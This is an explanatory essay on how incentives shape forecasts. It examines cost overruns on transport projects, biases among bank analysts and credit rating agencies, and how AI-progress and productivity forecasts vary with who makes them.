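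Flyvbjerg's side defends measuring overruns from the estimate at the decision to build, because legislators had that number in front of them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argue that promoters leave out safety and environmental features that they know they will have to add later. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better sidewalks and fences to its Blue Line light rail project at substantial cost. These additions improved the project, but if the planners had expected them all along, the original estimate was misleading. So the dispute over measurement depends partly on what planners knew, which is also the main question in the dispute over lying.

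Swedish cost forecasts look accurate when measured from the go-ahead, but estimates rise a lot before then. Eliasson followed 292 investments through the national plans from 2010 to 2022. Estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average between a project's first appearance in a plan and the point at which it was ready to start. In an overlapping group of 276 projects that finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were only 4 percent higher than the estimate at the go-ahead.

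The go-ahead is the formal decision, but Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan. Eliasson therefore thinks the early estimate determines what the country builds. He works for a university and for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans these projects. Using the go-ahead as the starting point would have made his employer look better.

A minority of Swedish projects with extreme increases also pushed up the average. Half of the projects had cost increases of 20 percent or less before they were ready to start. The most common change was close to zero, so early estimates seem to reflect a project's most likely cost instead of its average cost. If nine projects in ten cost 100 million and the tenth costs 400 million, an estimator who writes down 100 million each time is usually right, but the ten projects together cost 30 percent more than estimated. The UK government's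 *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* similarly reports that traditional methods can predict the most likely cost accurately and still lead to large overruns.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The best test for selection would be to have independent estimators reassess every proposal, including the rejected ones. In the bridge example, the new estimates would average 100 million in both groups, up from 80 million for the approved bridges and down from 120 million for the rejected ones. If the first estimators had been optimistic or dishonest, the average estimate across all proposals would rise.

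Eliasson and Fosgerau had no data on the true costs of rejected projects, and they propose a test that needs only completed ones. If selection contributes to forecast errors, forecasts should be more accurate for projects that turn out well, because a poor project needs a large error in its favor to win approval and an excellent one does not. They did not run this test, and it would not rule out deception, because the promoters of poor projects also have the most reason to lie.

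To distinguish optimism from deception, researchers need forecasts made under different incentives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest comparing projects that compete for money or votes with those that governments fund by formula, as the United States does with most highways. Roads have smaller overruns than railways, which fits the idea that promoters deliberately understate costs when they have to compete. But selection would produce the same pattern, since a formula leaves less room for choosing whatever looks cheapest. Rail costs may also be harder to estimate.

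Documents or confidential testimony showing that planners believed one number and published another would be much stronger evidence of deception. Wachs collected such testimony for a few projects. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues called for interviews or surveys covering many projects, and said that without this evidence they could not offer final proof of lying.

### Correcting forecasts with the record of similar projects

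Planners can reduce overruns without knowing their cause. In reference class forecasting, they look at how far similar past projects missed their estimates and adjust the new estimate accordingly, an adjustment called an uplift.

Suppose ten earlier rail lines overran by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 105 percent. The average is 40 percent, so a city that estimates a new line at 1 billion should expect to pay about 1.4 billion. For an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, it would need to set aside 1.6 billion, because eight of the ten lines overran by 60 percent or less.

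The UK Treasury made the method mandatory for large projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun on large British projects fell from 38 percent before the change to 5 percent afterward. British projects also stayed within budget more often than their target required, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, met their budgets less often than their target required.

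The 38 percent comes from an earlier Treasury review of projects whose records no longer exist, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Overruns also fell partly because budgets were higher. If the line in the example costs 1.4 billion, it overruns the old budget by 40 percent but doesn't overrun the new one. Park's result shows that budgets became more realistic, but it doesn't show that Britain built more cheaply or chose better projects. A generous budget may even raise costs if managers spend whatever is available.

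Flyvbjerg expects the method to do little against deception where politics is the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it should still help if an independent agency does the checking, because the record of past projects does not depend on the promoter's claims. Promoters might lower their first estimates further to cancel out the uplift, but if the British figures are sound, they did not lower them enough to undo the improvement.

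Most other tests also favor the method. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found several comparisons in which the method beat conventional forecasts, including one of 420 buildings in Turkey. The exception was a study of Icelandic transport projects, where existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. In Norway, according to Eliasson, overruns fell sharply after the government brought in outside reviewers to check early cost estimates. Outside review would make both deception and optimism harder to sustain, but more precise estimates would also reduce overruns from selection.

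The evidence that passenger forecasts have improved is weaker. A US government study found that 68 percent of 19 newer rail projects carried less than four-fifths of the passengers forecast, compared with 84 percent in the sample studied by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who were unsure whether the difference was statistically significant.

A uniform uplift also can't correct a government's choice between projects. Suppose one tunnel is estimated at 90 million but would cost 110 million, and another is estimated at 110 million but would cost 90 million. After adding 40 percent to both estimates, the more expensive tunnel still looks cheaper. Eliasson therefore recommends that governments investigate more projects than they can afford and cancel those whose costs rise too far.

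## Do financial forecasts change when the paymaster changes?

Changes in incentives are easier to study in finance than in railway planning, because American banks and rating agencies have published opinions on the same companies for decades, and the way they were paid changed on several known dates. Researchers can also compare the opinions with later share prices and defaults.

### How banks earned money from the companies they rated

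A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage, which often belongs to an investment bank, and follows a group of companies, usually in one industry. She forecasts their profits and tells investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. The bank may also earn fees from those companies by advising on mergers or underwriting (organizing the sale of their new shares), so it can lose a client if she publishes a gloomy report.

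Michaely and Womack (1999) report in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that, in the 1990s, analysts who helped win underwriting business could receive bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not. A Morgan Stanley memo set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". In surveys of executives whose companies had recently gone public, about 75 percent named the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation as key factors in their choice of underwriter.

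But bias could also lower analysts' pay. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks more than 750 money managers and institutions to rank analysts, partly on their stock picks and profit forecasts, and brokerages use the ranking to set pay.

### Recommendations from the bank that sold the shares

Michaely and Womack examined 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Over the following year, analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations on these companies, 112 from the lead underwriter's own analysts and 102 from analysts at other banks. The table shows how the shares performed compared with those of companies of similar size.

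| Period | Lead underwriter recommended | Another bank recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Three months after | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| Twelve months after | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the underwriters' picks were 18.4 percentage points behind other brokers' picks. Adjusting for company size, industry and timing reduces the gap to 15.5 points, which is only just statistically significant. Prices rose less after underwriters' recommendations, so investors seem to have discounted them, but not by enough.

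Underwriters' analysts made worse picks than analysts at other banks. Underwriters examine a company closely before they sell its shares, but if that had given their analysts better information, their picks should have done better. Differences in skill between banks don't explain the gap either, because 12 of the 14 leading banks gave better advice on companies that other banks had taken public than on their own clients. If both kinds of advice had been equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 13 times in 1,000.

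This test doesn't rule out selection, because choosing an underwriter can involve a winner's curse, as choosing bridges does. Suppose a company is worth 100 million and five banks honestly value it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 million. The company hires the most optimistic bank, whose analyst keeps recommending shares that she overvalues by 20 percent. The four other banks value the company at 95 million on average, slightly too low. Over many such contests, every bank would be too optimistic about its own clients and a little too cautious about other banks' clients, even if every analyst gave an honest opinion.

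The timing of the recommendations looks more suspicious, because underwriters tended to recommend shares that had been falling, as if to prop up the price. But an analyst who sincerely believed in the original price would also see a bargain when it fell. Michaely and Womack say their data can't decisively separate the two explanations, so they asked 26 investment professionals which was more convincing. All 13 investment managers and 10 of the 13 investment bankers chose the conflict of interest. The bankers' answers are some evidence of bias because they went against the bankers' own interest, but a poll of 26 people only shows what the industry believes about itself.

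### Promotion for optimists

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tested whether banks rewarded analysts for optimistic forecasts, as would be expected if they wanted optimism. They used a database of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages to follow the careers of American analysts between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on analysts' pay, so they tracked moves between the ten or so most prestigious brokerages and the rest. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's profit forecasts were above the average of other analysts' forecasts for the same company.

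The least accurate analysts were about 62 percent more likely than others to move down to a less prestigious brokerage, and the most accurate were about 52 percent more likely to move up. But among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 90 percent more likely to move up and 38 percent less likely to move down. About 3 in 100 experienced analysts at less prestigious brokerages moved up in a typical year, so the chance for the most optimistic tenth was roughly 5 in 100.

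Hong and Kubik also conclude that optimism mattered more for analysts who covered their own bank's underwriting clients, and more during the stock market boom of the late 1990s, but their evidence for these claims is weaker. The result for underwriting clients is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and the increase in the reward for optimism after 1995 is not significant. The evidence that accuracy mattered less after 1995 is somewhat stronger.

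A bank that promotes optimists will end up with optimistic analysts through selection, even if no analyst ever changes a forecast. The same promotions also give ambitious analysts a reason to raise their forecasts, which would be influence, but career records alone can't show how many did so.

*Career concerns of banking analysts* comes closer to an answer by comparing the same analysts' profit forecasts for banks that might one day hire them and banks that were unlikely to. For possible future employers, their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic. This pattern did not appear in their forecasts for the other banks. A low final forecast helps a bank because its actual profits then look better by comparison. Sincere admiration for a possible employer could explain the early optimism, but not why the analysts turned pessimistic just before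 the results came out. Analysts who showed more of this bias were also more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation.

### Optimism from silence

Published forecasts can be too high without any pressure from a bank, because analysts choose which companies to write about. According to Stanford University's *The Trouble with Good News*, McNichols and O'Brien (1997) studied this choice in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, using data on 523 analysts at 129 brokerages and 3,774 companies, and found that analysts tended to add companies they had favorable information about. Lee and So (2016), in *Uncovering Expected Returns*, cite the same work as evidence that analysts drop companies that lose money.

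Suppose ten analysts expect a company to earn 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 million, and it earns 100 million. Their average forecast is right. If the four most pessimistic analysts stop covering the company, the average of the other six is about 117 million, which is 17 percent too high even though each forecast is honest.

This is an example of the selection explanation, with analysts choosing which companies to cover. It also complicates Michaely and Womack's result, since some analysts who disliked a new company may have published nothing about it. But conflicts of interest may have caused some of that silence. An analyst who publishes a harsh report risks losing her access to the company's managers and her bank's chance of future business. If she drops the company for that reason, her employer's interest has shaped the published record without altering any of the forecasts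 in it.

### What changed after the 2003 settlement

After the boom collapsed, American regulators accused the large banks of misleading investors. The Global Analyst Research Settlement, reached in 2003, involved 12 large investment banks, according to Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010) in *Conflicts of Interest and Analysts Behavior*. The settlement and related rules separated research from investment banking, so banks could no longer pay analysts out of the revenue from particular deals or take them to pitches for a company's business.

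Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared recommendations before and after the reforms. They found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative to investors, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. An analyst's chance of issuing an optimistic recommendation no longer depended on whether her bank did business with the company, though analysts at banks with such ties were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

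The disappearance of the gap between analysts with banking ties and other analysts is better evidence than the overall fall in optimism, which could have other causes. Share prices had crashed, and many analysts would have become less optimistic under any rules. Many brokerages also replaced a five-point rating scale (strong buy, buy, hold, sell, strong sell) with a three-point one (buy, hold, sell). A bank could then move its weaker buys to "hold" and report fewer buys without its analysts changing their view of any company. Neither the crash nor the new scale would obviously affect analysts with banking ties more than the rest.

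The gap closed after banks changed how they paid analysts. This favors influence, because a change in pay should not have closed the gap if analysts had simply admired their banks' clients. But the reforms also changed selection, since a company could no longer judge banks' analysts at the sales pitch and hire the bank with the most enthusiastic one. The settlement therefore shows that the commercial tie mattered, but it does not fully separate influence from selection.

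*Regulating the Financial Analysis Industry* examined a European directive that, like the American rules, aimed to curb conflicts of interest. It classed 2 percent of European recommendations as potentially biased by business ties, against 60 percent in the United States. The proportion of "buy" recommendations fell by 4.5 percent after the European rules and by 14 percent after the American ones. The proportion of "sell" recommendations rose by 2 percent and 7.6 percent, respectively. Recommendations changed more in the United States, where more of them were potentially biased, as one would expect if conflicts of interest had caused the optimism. However, the two sets of rules took effect at different times, so market conditions may explain part of the difference.

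GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later reviewed the research on the settlement and judged that the reforms were generally associated with better recommendations. But some incentives for bias remained. *Career concerns of banking analysts* found that analysts' bias toward possible employers grew stronger after the settlement, perhaps because getting a better job elsewhere mattered more once banks could not reward them for deals. Wu, Wilson and Wu note that regulators have since relaxed some of the provisions.

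Investors may also have protected themselves before the regulators acted. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, measured conflicts across all of a bank's services, not just underwriting. They found that analysts with larger conflicts made more optimistic recommendations, but investors discounted them. The returns Michaely and Womack measured suggest that investors in newly listed companies only partly discounted such recommendations.

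### When rating agencies changed customers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, once earned their money by selling ratings to investors. Now the company that issues a bond pays the agency to rate it, an arrangement called "issuer-pays". In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) describes the usual complaint that issuers can shop among agencies for the highest rating and agencies inflate ratings to win the business. He thinks this happens, but argues that stopping issuers from paying would not be enough to make ratings accurate.

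Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the interval as a natural experiment, because the two agencies were rating the same bonds for different customers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

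Moody's is a useful comparison because it faced the same recession as S&P between 1973 and 1975 but kept the same customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that S&P's average rating fell by 0.1 of a grade over that period and Moody's fell by 0.4. S&P would have become more generous by 0.3 of a grade relative to Moody's, even though its own ratings alone would suggest that it had become slightly stricter.

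Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only where its incentive to raise them was greatest, namely for bonds on which it could expect larger fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

Of all the studies of analysts and rating agencies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of who pays. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a move by S&P to safer borrowers could not by itself explain a rise in its ratings. Selection could still have affected the result if companies that expected a low rating from S&P stopped asking for one after 1974.

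The more serious alternative explanation is honest disagreement. A company that pays an agency may also share more private information with it, which could justify a higher rating. Some later research on the switch supports this explanation, finding that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. Private information might also explain why weaker issuers gained most, since outsiders know least about them, but it less easily explains why the size of the fee would matter. The change of paymaster very likely changed the ratings, but it is less certain whether it made them worse.

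### Overriding the model

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies earned fees from rating collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many debts, often linked to mortgages, and sells claims on them in slices. Losses hit the lowest slice first, so the top slice can be rated AAA even if the debts are risky. The issuer wants the AAA slice to be as large as possible, because investors accept a lower interest rate on it.

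*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and compared the size of the AAA slice that a leading agency's model supported with the size the agency approved. The agency frequently approved a larger slice than the model implied, and it made the biggest adjustments to CDOs for which the model supported only a small AAA slice.

Suppose a CDO holds 500 million of debt. The model supports an AAA slice of 60 percent, or 300 million, but the rating agency approves 72 percent, or 360 million. If the pool then loses 175 million, the AAA investors lose 35 million, because the slices below theirs total only 140 million. With the smaller AAA slice, the lower slices would have totaled 200 million and absorbed the whole loss.

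Choosing customers can't explain why one agency reached two answers for the same security. Griffin and Tang also found the adjustments hard to explain by things an experienced analyst may know and a model may leave out, such as the skill of the people managing the pool. Good judgment should have improved on the model, but the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The paymaster didn't change in this case, so it shows a favorable error but not how an agency paid by investors would have rated the same CDOs.

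*Rating Shopping or Catering?* goes further in separating selection from influence. In its data, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If agencies had rated honestly and issuers had only shopped for the most generous one, the slices with one rating should have been riskier, because the second agency may have refused to give them AAA. The agencies also adjusted ratings upward beyond their own models when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Shopping may still have played a part, but the upward adjustments in particular look like agencies changing their ratings to keep customers.

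### What a third agency did

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P. As Fitch grew, ratings from the two older agencies went up, matched the interest rates that investors demanded less closely and became worse at predicting default. Regulators and legislators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings.

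The last result is the most relevant to bias. Rising ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer, but then the ratings should have predicted default as well as before. Becker and Milbourn's finding is consistent with customers influencing the ratings, since each agency had more reason to fear that a strict rating would send the customer to a rival.

Fitch did not grow at random, though, and may have gained most in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) compares the claim that competition inflates ratings with the opposing view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations for a customer. It also treats Fitch's market share as something to be explained. Studying Fitch's growth is a weaker design than studying the 1974 switch, because there is no known date when one agency's incentive changed and the other's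 did not.

### Analysts whose party is out of power

Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2021), in *Partisan Professionals*, examined whether politics, rather than money, affects credit rating analysts. They used voter records to identify analysts' parties and found that analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered corporate ratings more often than those who did.

The study compared analysts of different parties who covered the same company in the same quarter, so the companies' own fortunes can't explain the gap. A fixed difference in temperament between the parties can't explain it either, because the stricter group is whichever party is out of the White House. The ratings of Democratic and Republican analysts also diverged sharply around the 2016 presidential election, when the White House was about to change parties.

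An election allows a comparison much like the one from S&P's change of customers. The analysts keep their jobs and their party, but their side gains or loses power. No one pays a Republican analyst to think less of a company under a Democratic president, so the most natural explanation is that partisans sincerely see a worse economy when the other party runs it. This comparison suggests that political conviction alone can change a professional's numbers, even when the task is much narrower than estimating the effects of a tax cut.

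Only the companies' later defaults could show which group's ratings are closer to the truth, and few rated companies default in any one year.

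## Do AI forecasts differ by who makes them?

Unlike credit ratings, most forecasts of AI progress are only a few years old, and many concern events decades away. Researchers can still compare different groups' predictions, check the few whose dates have passed, and examine cases in which a company paid for research or controlled its publication.

### What each group could gain

Four groups publish most of these forecasts, and each could gain from both high and low numbers.

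| Group | Possible gain from forecasting fast progress or large effects | Possible gain from forecasting slow progress or small effects |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Investment, customers and recruits | Less regulation and less alarm about jobs |
| Researchers worried about AI's dangers, and their funders | Attention, grants and support for safety rules | Credibility with people who distrust dramatic claims |
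| Banks and consultancies | Demand for AI shares and for advice on adopting AI | Business from clients who fear an overpriced market |
| Skeptical academics | Little, unless they study AI's effects | Attention as critics and support for their earlier work |

The laboratories' interests are the hardest to identify. Investors who expect AI to do most office work soon will pay more for a share of OpenAI, but voters who expect the same may demand limits on AI. A warning can also help a company if it leads to rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its favor, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

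A critic can find an interest behind any number an AI laboratory publishes, so researchers testing whether interests matter have to state the expected direction first. The most natural prediction is that laboratories will forecast faster progress and less harm than other people do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. His warning fits the prediction about progress but not the one about harm.

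The surveys that compare forecasters have interested funders too. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has long funded work on the risks of advanced AI, supported all three main surveys. The acknowledgments in two of them also name the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor, Craig Falls. If the foundation's concerns had shaped the results, the surveys would probably show human-level AI arriving soon.

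### Old predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. They tested a popular theory that people expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no clear sign of this pattern. Experts' predictions looked much like other people's, and more than a third of all predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

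AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, sorted the same collection more finely by occupation and got a different result. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that, among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth. It was 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside the field. Futurists, who had no laboratory to promote, gave the earliest median date, 2031.

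Selection could explain the gap between the two kinds of AI researcher. Suppose 100 students each expect human-level AI in a different year, from 2031 to 2130, and only the 20 with the earliest dates decide to work on it. The median date will be about 2040 for those 20 and about 2080 for all 100, although nobody has changed their mind. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers two other explanations. Researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as the Israeli curriculum team did, or know something that outsiders don't. All three explanations would produce similar curves, so the data can't distinguish between them.

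*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that today's surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

### Comparing people by where they work

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys experts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, with 339 experts. It compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people who work on policy, two groups at a time, on each question where an answer could imply faster or slower progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference.

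Chance alone would produce about 20. The same people answered every question, so one group that happened to include a few enthusiasts could account for the extra 12. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on the common belief that economists are skeptical of AI progress and AI companies' employees are optimistic about it.

They also warn that comparisons between such small groups can miss real differences. Two groups of 70 people will reliably show a statistically significant gap only if their averages are about half a standard deviation apart. With a gap that large, a random member of the more optimistic group would give a higher forecast than a random member of the other group about 63 percent of the time. A gap of that size could matter to someone reading the forecasts, and the survey could easily miss a smaller one.

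The panel does differ from laboratory leaders. Murphy and colleagues report that most of the panel rejected prominent leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Such early predictions are what we would expect from the laboratories' interests, and leaders have more at stake than their employees. But leaders may also have better information, and people who expect AI to take a century are unlikely to found companies to build it.

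*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from a final sample that included 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5 percent annual economic growth around 2030, and forecasts varied much less between groups than within them.

A larger gap appeared when Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. For the years just before 2050, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5 percent, while the median AI expert expected 5.3 percent. An economy doubles in about 20 years at the first rate and about 13 at the second. The AI experts include the policy researchers as well as company staff, so the gap can't be attributed to working for a laboratory. The gap could also reflect who took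 part, since only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey.

In the largest survey, run by AI Impacts in October 2023, 2,778 researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 50% chance of this by 2047. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected it significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A sponsor's interest doesn't obviously explain that difference. Researchers who had thought more about AI's risks also gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, but either the thinking or the worry may have caused the other.

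The forecasts depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers to name the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of reaching this level, and the answers implied 17 years. They asked the other half how likely it was by certain years, and those answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers. An organization that wanted to make AI look imminent could have asked only the first question, and readers of a one-line summary would not have noticed.

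The most recent medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a top-10-percent professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median date among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, was 2047. The results don't separate experts by employer, but they count against the idea that funding from a foundation worried about AI led to early dates, because 2050 is more than 20 years later than the laboratory leaders' predictions.

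The Forecasting Research Institute has itself made mistakes in describing its results. It asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030, but first reported the answers as the probability that each description would come true. It revised its report after readers pointed out the difference.

People with a stake in forecasting also dispute how to summarize the surveys. In February 2026 the institute published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for those views. Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts come from superforecasters working with AI, which suits its business. The institute runs ForecastBench, so it has a reason to want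 attention for the results. Readers can settle the dispute by checking the institute's full report.

### Whose forecasts have come true?

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit worried about the dangers of AI, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The project later graded its own predictions and estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The error is in the direction one would expect from people who want the public to take fast AI progress seriously, though the project published the unfavorable grade itself.

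The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have erred the other way. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one round of the institute's survey, which covered AI research and development. The median expert forecast a score of 14 percent on a coding benchmark, but a model reached 33 percent.

In the spring of 2026 the institute asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that the best model can complete 80 percent of the time. This was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, shortly before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all of the increase they had forecast by the end of the year had happened within a few weeks of the survey opening.

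Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated AI progress up to 2025. These groups don't share an employer or a cause, and superforecasters have no obvious reason to want slow progress. They may simply expect trends to return to normal, as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility did with productivity.

These records can't be ranked against each other because the scenario and the panel forecast different things, and being 25 percent too fast on a mixture of measures is hard to compare with being too low on one benchmark. A fairer comparison comes from a survey in which people with different views forecast the same results for 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the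 difference was not statistically significant.

Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to accuracy in long-range forecasts. Epoch points out that two people can expect the same scores and disagree about how much those scores mean. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, disagree partly about this. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so his forecast is much later than his commercial interest would suggest.

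### Why productivity estimates differ by a factor of 25

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity match the forecasters' interests much more closely than the surveys do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who has long criticized the direction of AI, estimated that it would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add 1.5 points a year to labor productivity, or output per hour. Anthropic's November 2025 estimate was 1.8 points.

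Part of this gap comes from the units. Anthropic's 1.8 points of labor productivity correspond to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity, which reduces the ratio from about 25 to about 16. Acemoglu's formula shows where most of the rest comes from:

ten-year gain = share of tasks AI can help with × share worth automating within ten years × saving on labor costs × labor's share of costs

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over a decade. He multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 percent), the share of those tasks that can be profitably automated within the decade (23 percent), the average saving in labor costs (27 percent) and labor's share of costs in the exposed tasks (0.535). The 27 percent is an average from early experiments with writers and customer service workers.

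Anthropic asked its own model, Claude, to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without AI. Its estimates implied that AI cuts the time by about 80 percent. Anthropic also assumed that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, so it doesn't limit the gain to tasks that firms find worth automating. Putting those two choices into Acemoglu's formula changes the result as follows.

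| Inputs | Calculation | Ten-year gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| With an 80% saving | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.80 × 0.535 | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| With full adoption as well | 0.199 × 1 × 0.80 × 0.535 | 8.5% | 0.8 points |

Two inputs therefore account for most of the gap to Anthropic's 1.1 points. Both of Anthropic's choices are generous, because people bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at and spend time checking its answers after the conversation ends. Acemoglu's choices may be too cautious, because he relied on experiments with early systems and took the 23 percent from a study of image recognition, which can cost more to set up than a chatbot.

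Estimates also vary a lot among people who have no product to sell. Karger and colleagues cite the economists Aghion and Bunel, who put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks are worth automating. Karger and colleagues also cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which projects that AI will raise output by only 1.5 percent by 2035. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Academic estimates therefore cover nearly the whole range between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's.

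Neither Goldman Sachs nor Anthropic has stuck to its highest figure. In 2024 Goldman published a skeptical report on AI spending that included an interview with Acemoglu and the doubts of its own head of stock research. In January 2026 Anthropic lowered its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks that Claude fails to complete. A company that only wanted a high estimate would have had no reason to publish the correction.

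Karger and colleagues found that experts who disagree about the economy in 2050 mostly disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less about how soon it will arrive. The dispute over Acemoglu's inputs fits this finding, because those inputs concern adoption and savings. The finding contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement.

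### Economists leaving OpenAI

Cunningham worked on OpenAI's economic research team until September 2025. That December, WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which quotes the report's opening. The sources said the change had contributed to at least two members leaving the team.

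In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek. *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* (Landymore) reports that an economist who had worked with OpenAI told WIRED the company was increasingly publishing work that flatters its own technology. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, said when he left in 2024 that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. In the same reorganization, OpenAI's economic researchers moved to its new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024).

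OpenAI denies suppressing research. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes because it puts the technology into the world. Landymore summarizes this as a call to build solutions as well as publish research on problems.

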